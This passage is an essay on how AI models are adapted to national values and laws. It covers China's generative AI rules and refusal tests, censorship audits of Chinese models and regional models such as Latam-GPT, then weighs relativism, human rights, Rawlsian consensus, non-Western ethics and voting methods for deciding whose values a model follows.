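A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China can't make balanced answers the default on every subject. Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values. The Communist Party introduced these twelve values in 2012, and they include prosperity, harmony, equality, the rule of law and patriotism. The article also prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. These prohibitions matter more in practice than the list of values, because nobody can test an answer for "harmony" without deciding what counts as a breach.

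A service that could influence public opinion also has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A technical document of February 2024 set numerical requirements for meeting the legal duty, and a national standard later built on it. Providers had to prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, along with a bank of questions the model should refuse and another of questions it should not.

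| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refusals |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refusals |

Without the third test, a model could pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. That test had to include questions on China's political system and history, so the developer had to teach the model acceptable answers as well as when to refuse.

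A model can pass on average while failing completely on one subject. If 50 of the bank's 2,000 questions concern separatism, a model could get all 50 wrong and still score 97.5%, far above the pass mark. Regulators seem not to rely on the company's own figures. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were themselves putting batches of questions to companies' models, many on politically sensitive subjects.

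Audits of the answers find clear effects on political questions. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) compared Chinese and American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. Because the center is part of a rival government, there is reason to check its choice of questions, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

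Ozerov found in 2026 that newer Chinese models were not uniformly pro-government. Pan and Xu tested older models, and a company may also filter its Chinese app more strictly than a model it releases abroad. An audit of one version of a model is therefore poor evidence about another.

The rule has done less to make the models' general values resemble those of Chinese people, and audits still find American values in them. The state tests the models' answers about the party, the nation and public order. It has much less reason to care how they answer questions such as whether children should learn obedience.

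### Demands from other governments

In July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" in the American government. Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet this last condition by disclosing documents such as the model's specification or its hidden instructions.

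The American order is much narrower than the Chinese measures. It governs government purchases, so a company can decline to sell to the government and still offer the same chatbot to the public. A Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot lawfully offer its service to the public in China. The American order can still affect private users, since a company that sells to the government may prefer to maintain one model for everyone. The order is less neutral than its principle, because it names "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, a description many Americans would dispute.

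India briefly tried to control the release of AI models. On 1 March 2024, soon after Google's Gemini gave an answer about prime minister Narendra Modi that angered a minister, the government advised platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models. It dropped the permission requirement two weeks later. Turkey instead acted against particular answers. In July 2025, a court used existing law to block some posts by the chatbot Grok that insulted President Erdoğan and others, but it did not tell the developer what values to train into the model.

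### National and regional models

Some governments and companies would rather build their own model than ask a foreign developer to adapt one. OpenAI argues that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models. Many national projects accept that limit and further train a foreign model, whose weights are public, on local text.

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates Latam-GPT, a regional example, with universities, libraries and other institutions across Latin America, and launched it in February 2026. Press reports put the cost at about 550,000 dollars, most of it from the regional development bank CAF and the centre's own budget, with computing from Amazon Web Services. The team collected more than eight terabytes of text, including regional material that is scarce in English-language collections, and built the model on Meta's Llama 3.1.

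Sahabat-AI is an Indonesian project led by the technology group GoTo and the telecoms operator Indosat. They launched it in November 2024 with government support. It builds on SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asia funded by Singapore's government. SEA-LION itself draws on open models from Google and Meta. The first version of Sahabat-AI added text and instructions in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese.

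Developers add little local text compared with what the starting model was trained on. One of the first Sahabat-AI models was built by training Google's Gemma 2 model on about 50 billion more tokens, or pieces of words. Google had already trained Gemma 2 on about 8 trillion, so the new text added about 0.6%. Text used later in training can influence a model more than its share suggests, especially on subjects the original text hardly covered. But 0.6% more text is unlikely to replace everything the model had learned about subjects such as divorce or obedience.

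Sahabat-AI's published tests covered language tasks and Indonesian school subjects. Good results help a Javanese speaker whom other chatbots misunderstand, but they are not evidence that the model reflects Indonesian values. Latam-GPT's supporters likewise mainly cite its knowledge of the region's history and culture. The small Hindi, Russian and Arabic models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested also give little reason to expect that a model built for a particular language or region will reflect local values.

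A better test would ask a national model and the model it was built from the same questions about values. If their answers about family duties were equally close to those Indonesians give, the local training would have taught only language and facts. If the answers differed, researchers could train one copy on the local text alone and another on the instructions alone to find out which caused the difference. The instructions deserve particular attention because developers often use a commercial model to write them, and the Indonesian text it produces can reflect that model's values about family life.

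Who owns a model can affect its values, as can its data. Saudi Arabia's Humain, which the state's investment fund owns, launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and promoted its grasp of Islamic culture and values. The fund answers to the government, so users have reason to ask whether "Islamic values" means what Saudis believe or what the state wants them to hear. Latam-GPT involves many institutions in several countries, which makes it harder for any single government to set the model's answers.

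### Does localization serve censorship?

Critics of localization fear that when a government asks for a model that respects local culture, the developer will deliver one that leaves out the government's opponents. Such omissions are harder to notice in a chatbot's single fluent answer than in search results, where a reader may see that a newspaper is missing. The developer has a commercial reason to comply, since refusing may mean losing the country's market.

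OpenAI's safeguards are a serious answer to part of this concern. A pupil who sees a notice that the law required an omission knows there is something to look for elsewhere. The promise to keep the balance of facts rules out subtler censorship, such as mentioning an opposition party only to discredit it. A developer that refuses every local legal demand may have to leave the country, and people there could end up with a model that gives no such notices.

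The first of two large gaps in the safeguards concerns law. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allowed localization to override even the stricter rules where legal compliance required it. According to thezvi, the 2026 text still treats violating applicable laws as a matter for root-level rules. In a country where criticizing the president is a crime, complying with the law could therefore mean removing the criticism and leaving only the notice, if the law permits one.

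The second gap is that OpenAI's promises about notices and balance cover only its own consumer products. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encouraged developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles but did not require it. A ministry that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model would have to respect the red lines, but it might not have to tell users when it left something out. The same appears to be true of a school edition such as the Estonian one, unless its contract adds the duty. OpenAI's answer was that people can always use its consumer products, but this helps only where those products are available.

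Outsiders can partly check whether models follow developers' published rules. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec with a record of changes, and in March 2026 it released a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's claims as possible. The company warns that training can lag behind the text or teach a model the wrong behavior. Independent researchers also run tests, such as *SpecEval* (2025), which covers several developers' published rules. But such tests usually reach a model through the developer's programming interface, so they can miss hidden instructions or filters that the company adds to an app in one country.

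An auditor looking for undisclosed omissions needs accounts inside and outside the country. She can ask the same questions many times from both, in the same language, and compare the answers. If she asks 300 questions chosen at random from a long list of sensitive subjects and finds no undisclosed omissions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300) at 95% confidence. If the government wants only one name omitted and that name isn't on the list, the audit will miss it however many questions she asks.

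When a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without the operator's filters and compare its answers with those of the official service. This helps distinguish what the model learned in training from what the app removes afterwards. Users can also change the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 that answered questions the original had avoided. A pupil with a school account doesn't have that option, and Perplexity's version reflects the company's own judgement of what an uncensored answer is.

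Questioning a model cannot reveal a contract between its developer and a ministry, or a government request that the developer quietly refused. Outsiders can learn about these only if the developer publishes the demands it receives from each government and how it responded, as Google has long done for requests to remove search results and videos.

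## Arguments about whose values a model should reflect

If every AI company published the demands it receives from governments, outsiders would know who had shaped a model's answers, but they would still disagree about who should shape them. A common view is that a model should follow the values of the place where people use it, because nobody's values are correct for everyone.

### The argument from relativism

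People who hold this view often rely on an argument like this one:

1. Societies disagree about basic moral questions.
2. The best explanation is that moral judgements are true only relative to a society's standards.
3. If so, no society should impose its standards on another.
4. A developer that gives its model the same values everywhere imposes one society's standards on the others.
5. Therefore a model should follow the values of the society where people use it.

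Some apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Suppose doctors in one country hide fatal diagnoses from patients because they believe bad news hastens death, while doctors in another country reveal them. Both groups may agree that doctors must not harm their patients, and medical evidence could settle their disagreement. But facts are unlikely to settle every moral disagreement. The value surveys found wide gaps between countries on religion and sexual morality, and two people who agree about every consequence of a divorce can still disagree about whether it is wrong. So societies probably disagree about some basic moral questions, though fewer than it seems.

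Even if all the facts fail to resolve a disagreement, the question may still have only one right answer. David Wong, a philosopher who defends relativism, concedes this in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (2023). People may lack the evidence to settle a question that has a single answer, or they may believe what suits them. Someone who has done well in life may think he did it alone, because he remembers his struggles better than the help he received, and this will affect what he thinks the rich owe the poor. A relativist has to show that such explanations don't account for every important disagreement.

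Arguing from relativism to tolerance has a logical problem. As Ess (2020) points out in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, relativists who demand tolerance from everyone assert a universal norm while denying that any exist. Relativism also creates no duty of tolerance for a society whose own standards don't include one. A relativist can reply that tolerance is part of her own morality and that she asks it only of people who share it. This reply is consistent, but it gives a developer from an intolerant society no reason to tolerate other values.

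The argument also treats each society as if it had one set of values. In a review of David Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gowans imagines a few Confucian families in the largely individualistic United States. If American norms determine what is morally true there, these families are mistaken about family duties simply because their neighbours outnumber them. By the same reasoning, someone who condemned slavery in a society that accepted it would have been wrong until enough people agreed with her. A model that follows local values may avoid imposing Californian values on a country, but it still imposes the majority's values on everyone there who rejects them.

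It might also make those values harder to change. In his interview with Weng, Capurro cites the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who calls moral and legal rules a society's "symbolic immune system". Capurro adds that such a system can become a danger if it can't adapt to new situations. If millions of people took advice from a model that repeated the norms of ten years ago, reformers would face one more obstacle.

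### A relativism with limits

David Wong's own theory, which he calls pluralistic relativism, avoids several of these objections. Wong grew up in a Chinese American family in the Midwest. His mother told him she didn't understand the American obsession with happiness, because meeting one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered most. He partly agreed with her and partly wanted to be free. He calls this moral ambivalence, in which a person sees that a view she disagrees with is reasonable and becomes less sure that only her own can be right.

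Wong finds the same conflict in the film *A Great Wall* (1986). A girl in China learns about privacy from the son of a visiting Chinese American family, then objects when her mother opens her letters. The mother doesn't understand why she should need permission to know what is going on in her daughter's life. He thinks both sides in such conflicts usually accept the same values, here closeness and privacy, but rank them differently.

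He explains why neither ranking need be a mistake by starting from the function of morality, which is to help people cooperate and individuals flourish. Human nature limits how a morality can do this. Because people are partly selfish, a workable morality must include some norm of returning good for good. It must also support close relationships, such as those in families, because people need them to become capable of planning and acting. These limits rule out many moralities, but more than one satisfies them. Within the limits, a group's own priorities help determine what is morally true for its members.

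On this theory, a society can therefore be wrong, but there is also a basis for tolerance. Since reasonable people will always disagree, every adequate morality needs what Wong calls accommodation, which means seeking to live peacefully with people who hold conflicting moral views and, where possible, learning from them or compromising. In *Cosmopolitanism's Uneasy Relationship with Pluralism* (2025), he adds a form of humility, which involves trying to learn how other people came to their views without first having to decide who is right.

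Minorities remain a problem for Wong's theory. Wong could say that the Confucian families also belong to the Confucian tradition, and that their values are correct by its standards. But Gowans points out that most people belong to several groups whose values conflict. If each mixture of groups had its own moral truths, the theory would come close to implying that every person's morality is true for that person. Gowans also thinks a universalist could accept much of Wong's evidence, since a single principle can require different acts in different circumstances. Mahayana Buddhists would dispute one of the limits, because they believe that everyone can overcome self-interest completely.

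If Wong is right, a model should follow local values only within limits. If two societies rank closeness and privacy differently, a care robot might be right to tell Annie's daughter about the tablets in one and right to keep quiet in the other. But majority approval wouldn't justify a model in following a local norm that falls outside the limits. Somebody would still have to judge where the limits lie and which of Annie's groups counts.

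### The developer, the law or the majority

Developers may not need to settle the debate about relativism. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that in practice developers can align a model only with people's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs are true. Even if a company found the true moral theory, it couldn't convince everyone by evidence and argument. If it built the theory into a powerful technology anyway, it would impose its values on those who disagreed. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles. They could come from the developer, the law, the national majority or the individual user, or they could be human rights or other principles that people with different outlooks can accept.

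One argument for relying on the developer's judgement is that its staff know the system and can see risks that one user or one country cannot. Another is that somebody has to answer for the result. But developers can impose values without noticing. Ess describes a 1998 study of the Ngaluma, Injibandi and Banjima peoples in Australia, whose rules restrict which members may hold certain knowledge and forbid speaking the names of the dead. Western designers assumed that information systems should be open to everyone. A chatbot that named a dead elder would break the rule on names, even if nobody at the company had ever considered it. Ess calls the spread of such built-in values "computer-mediated colonization".

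A developer could respond by using its own judgement only to prevent serious harm and leaving everything else to others. That would reduce the problem, but the developer would still decide what counts as serious harm.

Local law is public, and in a democracy the people who live under it can change it, whereas a company's staff have no mandate from them. But some laws serve only the rulers, and Gabriel says that governing a territory doesn't give someone the right to decide how people use AI there. A defender of local law can answer that obeying a law is different from adopting its values. A company may have to withhold some answers in a country, but it doesn't have to train its model to say that the law is just. This is a good argument for limited compliance, but anyone who makes it concedes that the law can't supply the model's values.

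Letting the national majority decide a model's values seems more democratic. Gabriel finds it intuitively appealing to align AI with principles of justice that a society has endorsed, as when American critics judge parole algorithms by the ideas of fairness behind their own criminal justice system. But he gives three reasons to look beyond a society's own principles: some societies endorse oppressive practices, decent groups with different moral views still come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide by country. The last reason is weaker than it was in 2020 because developers now adapt models to particular countries, but the other two still hold.

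In Kuwait, for example, custom was against young men and women talking without a chaperone. According to research that Ess cites, they talked at length in internet chatrooms, and some of these conversations led to love marriages. A chatbot that reflected the majority's values would have had to discourage such conversations.

Majorities often have opinions about other people's private lives, and Gabriel warns that automatically counting such opinions can restrict those people's freedom. If 60% of people in Annie's country want her robot to inform her daughter, nearly all of them are expressing a preference about someone else's family. The developer could count only people's preferences about their own lives, but then Annie's preference alone would decide the matter. Majorities have a better claim to decide questions that affect everyone, such as whether delivery robots may film people on the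 pavement.

Governments and companies can also misuse the appeal to local values. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong describes how they can claim either that the local culture lacks a value such as privacy or that it holds a conflicting one, such as a belief that state intervention is good. Outsiders can check such claims. Ess argues that people in China and Thailand do value privacy, but mainly the privacy of the family or group. A government there that reads family messages could not honestly defend itself by saying that nobody in the country cares about privacy.

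### The user's own choice

If Annie lives with the consequences, perhaps the robot should follow her instructions. She knows her daughter better than any pollster does, and a robot that asks her doesn't need a theory of Irish or Japanese culture.

But people who are misinformed or addicted sometimes want things that harm them. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation. A model that followed the wishes of a woman who had always put up with mistreatment might help her keep putting up with it. Training the model to follow the wishes she would have if she were rational and well informed might help, but somebody would have to work out what those wishes were.

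Users also ask for things that affect others. For example, the mother in *A Great Wall* might ask a model to translate her daughter's letters. One solution is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. It would stop a model from helping a stalker, but it doesn't settle the mother's request, because she and her daughter disagree about whether reading the letters is a harm.

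### Human rights as a minimum

Human rights are a standard that most governments have endorsed, at least on paper. People support them for different reasons, such as a belief that human life is sacred or that rights are part of a contract between citizen and state. Gabriel notes that philosophers have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A model that followed human rights would not help a government torture a prisoner, even if most people in that country approved.

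Human rights are much less helpful in the case of the tablets. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy and family, but it doesn't specify what to do when protecting a mother's privacy means keeping information from her daughter. As Gabriel observes, widely accepted rights mostly forbid things. Rights to goods and services would give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so applying them to a household robot requires further argument. Cansu Canca, writing for United Nations University in *AI & Global Governance* (2019), rejects the idea that the Declaration could replace ethics.

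Critics have long complained that universal rights leave too little room for local culture, and *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* applies this complaint to AI. Pak-Hang Wong would keep the human rights approach but argues that it has to consider cultural values, for both philosophical and practical reasons. One practical reason is that people are less likely to defend a right they regard as foreign. The best reply to the critics is therefore to treat human rights as a minimum and use some other standard for most questions beyond it.

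### Principles that different people can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens who disagree about religion and the good life could live under the same just institutions. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless to God, while an atheist may support it because people should run their own lives.

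Gabriel suggests looking for such a consensus about AI. He thinks it is too early to say that one exists, because the guidelines that seem to agree come mainly from rich countries and use words such as "fairness" in different senses. A real consensus would have to include people from all regions, give concrete guidance and keep its support once people had seen the principles in practice.

Rawls also proposed a thought experiment that does not depend on existing agreement. People choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their position in society. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and prohibit uses that benefit nobody. They might also insist on human control and on benefits for the worst off. Someone who did not know whether they would be Annie or her daughter, or whether they would live in Osaka or Cork, would have good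 reason to want the robot to ask Annie, while her mind is still clear, what it should report and to whom.

A harder problem is that some people reject Rawls's starting point. He sought agreement among people who regard one another as free and equal. Someone who believes that women must obey their husbands doesn't regard women that way, so a follower of Rawls can give his objection less weight. The objector may reasonably answer that a consensus that excludes his view is just another set of values imposed on him. The follower of Rawls can reply that every standard excludes somebody, and that it is fairer to exclude people who want to rule over others than the people they want to rule. This is a good reply, but it isn't neutral because it depends on a belief in equality.

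Ess thinks Rawls's approach can lead to groups merely putting up with one another. This is a little unfair to Rawls, who contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce that lasts only until one side grows stronger. But Ess offers a useful alternative, based on Aristotle's observation that we call both an apple and an appetite "healthy". The apple contributes to health and the appetite is a sign of it, so the two meanings differ but both refer to health. In the same way, two cultures can share a norm and interpret it differently.

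Researchers who wanted to record people in public faced stricter rules in Norway than in the United States, but in both countries the rules depended on what the people being recorded would expect. A model could likewise protect privacy everywhere, while treating a diagnosis as private to the patient in Germany and to the family in Thailand.

The weakness of this approach is that almost any practice can be presented as an interpretation of a respectable norm. A government might, for example, describe reading everyone's messages as protecting the nation's privacy. Ess relies on practical wisdom to tell good interpretations from bad ones, and he accepts that people will often disagree and sometimes be mistaken. A developer using this approach would therefore have to choose whose practical wisdom to trust.

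### Confucian, Buddhist and Ubuntu proposals

Much of the argument so far has started from individuals with their own rights or preferences, but other traditions start from a different basic unit.

In Confucian ethics, a person becomes fully human through relationships, and her duties depend on whether she is a daughter, a friend or a ruler. *Li*, often translated as ritual or propriety, is the conduct that keeps these relationships in order. Jecker and Chung (2025), in *Lessons from li*, draw on it for a way to handle conflicts of values in global bioethics. Confucian ethics might favour telling Annie's daughter about the tablets, because she can't care for her mother properly without knowing. In the *Analects*, Confucius also says that a child may gently remonstrate with her parents but must remain respectful if they don't listen. So the daughter might have a claim to know about the tablets,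 but none to force her mother to take them.

Buddhists regard the separate self as an illusion and clinging to it as a source of suffering. On this view, an individual's right to privacy can't be fundamental, although a Buddhist can still condemn spying that comes from greed or ill will. United Nations University has published a Buddhist account of AI ethics that treats social bias as an unsatisfactory condition to remove, so an algorithm fails if its results deepen the bias. A robot built on similar lines might be judged by whether its message to the daughter would reduce or increase suffering in the household.

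Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, holds that "a person is a person through other persons". In *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022), the philosopher Thaddeus Metz develops ideas from African traditions into a general theory that he argues explains our moral intuitions at least as well as standard forms of utilitarianism. On his account, right actions honour people's capacity for harmonious relationships, in which they share a way of life and care for one another's good. Secretly reporting on Annie would damage such a relationship, but a robot that helped her to shut her daughter out might damage one too.

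Jecker and Nakazawa want to combine Western and Japanese guidance on robots because they think Western caution and Japanese optimism are each valid but incomplete. They would keep the five cautious principles that dominate international guidelines and add fuller versions of six hopeful ones: beneficence, freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. They draw the content of these six from Japan's "moonshot" research goals, which include robots that people feel comfortable with and that learn and act alongside them. The combined principles would restrain excessive enthusiasm while reminding people that some risks are worth taking.

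A list of eleven values is more balanced than a list of five, but it doesn't determine which value should take priority when two conflict. Privacy is on the cautious side of the list, while solidarity, on the hopeful side, includes making robots part of the family. If Annie's robot is to be part of the family, somebody has to decide whether it may keep her secrets from the rest of the family. The moonshot goals are also a government research programme, and what a government funds is weak evidence of its people's values.

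How much these traditions disagree about what the robot should do depends on the case. If Annie has collapsed, supporters of all of them would want it to call for help. If she has refused one harmless tablet, a liberal would want the robot to talk to her first because the choice is hers, and a Confucian or a follower of Ubuntu might want the same because going behind her back would harm the relationship. They are more likely to disagree if she keeps refusing an important medicine and forbids the robot to tell anyone. A liberal will usually accept her decision if her mind is clear, but someone who sees the illness as a family matter may think the daughter should know.

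People can therefore agree for different reasons, and a developer can use that agreement. But it is most reliable for the cases they have discussed. In a new case, their different reasons may lead them to different answers.

### Counting people or counting countries

Asking everyone and adding up the answers does not settle these arguments, because the result can depend on whether the developer counts people or countries. Suppose a company is considering one rule for its model in three countries. Country A has 100 million people, of whom 60% favour the rule. Countries B and C have 10 million people each, and 10% in each favour it. About 52% of the combined population favours the rule, but it has majority support in only one of the three countries.

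Counted by person, the rule has 60 + 1 + 1 = 62 million supporters out of 120 million, so it wins with about 52%. Counted by country, it loses by two to one. The company could also let each country or each user decide:

| Who decides | Result | People who get what they favour |
|---|---|---|
| All the people together | Rule adopted everywhere | 62 million (52%) |
| The three countries, with one vote each | Rule rejected everywhere | 58 million (48%) |
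| Each country for itself | Adopted in A, rejected in B and C | 78 million (65%) |
| Each user for herself | Varies from user to user | 120 million (100%) |

Smaller units do better in the last column, which counts satisfied people. This measure gives every person equal weight and gives countries no weight of their own, so someone who wants to protect small cultures from large ones would reject it. The result in the last row also depends on the assumption that people care only about the rule for their own use. Believers, for example, may not be content to switch off insults about their religion on their own phones if the model still writes them for other people.

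Counting by country makes the result depend on borders. If A split into ten countries of 10 million people, each with the same 60% support, the rule would win by ten to two without anyone changing their mind. Counting by person means that 61 million people in A could outvote everyone else, including all of B and C, on a matter that hardly concerns A. The company cannot calculate which problem is worse.

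With three options, even a simple majority of countries may not produce a winner. Suppose the robot could tell the daughter, ask Annie first or keep silent, and three countries rank the options like this:

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Tell | Ask | Silence |
| E | Ask | Silence | Tell |
| F | Silence | Tell | Ask |

Two of the three countries prefer telling to asking, two prefer asking to silence, and two prefer silence to telling, so each option loses a majority vote to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy every condition on a short list of mild ones, so any voting rule a developer picks will violate at least one of them.

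### Countries as voters

A society could decide which options are acceptable instead of choosing a single winner. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this approach, which they call collective consent, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each voter rates the options and marks those she can accept. The researchers give three reasons for excluding an option: too few voters accept it, it disproportionately harms a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

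One way to protect minorities is to let a group of voters block an option if all its members reject it and agree that enough other options are better. For a group of s out of n voters, "enough" means more than a share 1 − s/n of all the options. With 137 voters and 100 options, a group of 14 would have to agree that the same 90 options were better, while a larger group would need fewer. This veto alone can let through options that hardly anyone accepts, so a second version replaces n with the number of voters who accept the option. The same 14 voters would then need 89 better options if all the other 123 voters accepted it, but only 81 if 70 voters did. Under this version, any option that a majority rejects fails automatically.

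Dong and colleagues treated countries as voters in one of their five datasets. They used the Moral Machine's car-crash dilemmas to estimate how much weight players in each of 137 countries gave to 24 features, such as a victim's age. They then generated 100 random policies at a time and calculated how well each policy suited each country. In some versions, a country accepted its top 20, 30 or 40 policies. In the others, it accepted any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas where it had a strong preference. The researchers ran 60 of these elections, and the table shows how many went wrong in each of three ways.

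| Rule for accepting policies | Accepted a policy that most countries reject | Accepted a policy that a minority could block | Accepted a disputed policy when a unanimous one existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approval | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Minority veto | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Veto weighted by approval | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Weighted veto, then exclusion of clearly inferior policies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting minorities made no difference to majority approval here, because the majority rule never accepted a policy that a minority of countries could have blocked. Protection did matter when Dong and colleagues applied the rules to individuals' rankings of chatbot answers in OpenAI's CoVal data. In 50 of 319 cases, majority approval accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked.

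Each of the 60 elections contained at least one policy that all 137 countries accepted. This would almost never happen if countries had picked their top 20 policies independently, so it is further evidence that Moral Machine players in different countries want similar things. Countries are unlikely to be as unanimous about religion or sex.

The acceptance is also artificial. People did not say which policies they would accept, and a country assumed to accept its top 20 is counted as accepting them even if its people would find all 100 appalling. Each country has a single set of weights, so minorities within it have no separate say, and a country of a billion people counts the same as one of a million. A policy that every country accepts can still be unjust. Players generally preferred to spare people of high status, so all 137 countries could accept a policy that sacrifices a homeless man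 to save an executive.

The last rule in the table is itself a strong moral choice, because whenever some policy has unanimous support, one country's objection is enough to exclude another policy that the other 136 accept. That may be sensible for limits on a dangerous machine, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a model may discuss divorce. The paper is valuable because it makes such choices explicit, so people can argue about them before anyone votes.

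### Advice that the law condemns

Suppose a man of 24 lives in a country where sex between men is a crime and nine in ten people think it wrong. He asks a chatbot how to meet other gay men safely, and whether to tell his parents that he is gay. The candidate answers would probably lead to these replies:

| Whose values count | What the model does |
|---|---|
| The developer | Whatever the company decides; it might help him, or refuse for fear of losing the market |
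| Local law | Explains the law and refuses to help him meet anyone |
| The national majority | Urges him to change his life |
| The user | Helps with both questions |
| Human rights | Helps him protect his privacy and safety |
| Principles that different people can accept | Warns him of the danger and tells the truth about the law; the rest is in dispute |

Human rights law gives some support to a man who faces prison under a law against sex between men. In 1994, in *Toonen v. Australia*, the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that such a law in Tasmania violated the right to privacy. The man's government may reject that interpretation and would probably say that its culture has other values, but he belongs to that culture too and is the one the law would punish.

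The majority's claim is weak here, because its preference concerns other people's private lives. The law's claim is stronger in one respect, because if the company breaks the law, the government may block the chatbot for everyone, including other gay users who rely on it. That risk could justify refusing to suggest places to meet, but not telling the user that he is wicked or withholding a warning that the police use dating apps to trap people. The company also has to consider his safety after the conversation ends, since a court might order it to hand over what he wrote.

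People divide differently on the question about his parents. A liberal might say he owes them no explanation. A Confucian might give more weight to his duties as a son, and someone guided by Ubuntu might give more weight to the damage that a lasting secret would do to the family. All of them could agree that he should not speak if his father is likely to report him or beat him. If the parents are merely conservative, the model could ask what he hopes for from them before giving advice.

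Now suppose the father is the user. He suspects his son is gay and asks the same chatbot how to read the messages on his son's phone. If the user's wishes decide the matter, the model should help him. Most people in the country might approve, and the law might not forbid it. Human rights count against helping. So does the harm principle, provided the model treats exposure as a harm even though the father sincerely believes he is saving his son. A developer who wants the model to help the son and refuse the father therefore needs a standard that protects people outside the conversation, and must be willing to defend it in a country where most people would side with the father.
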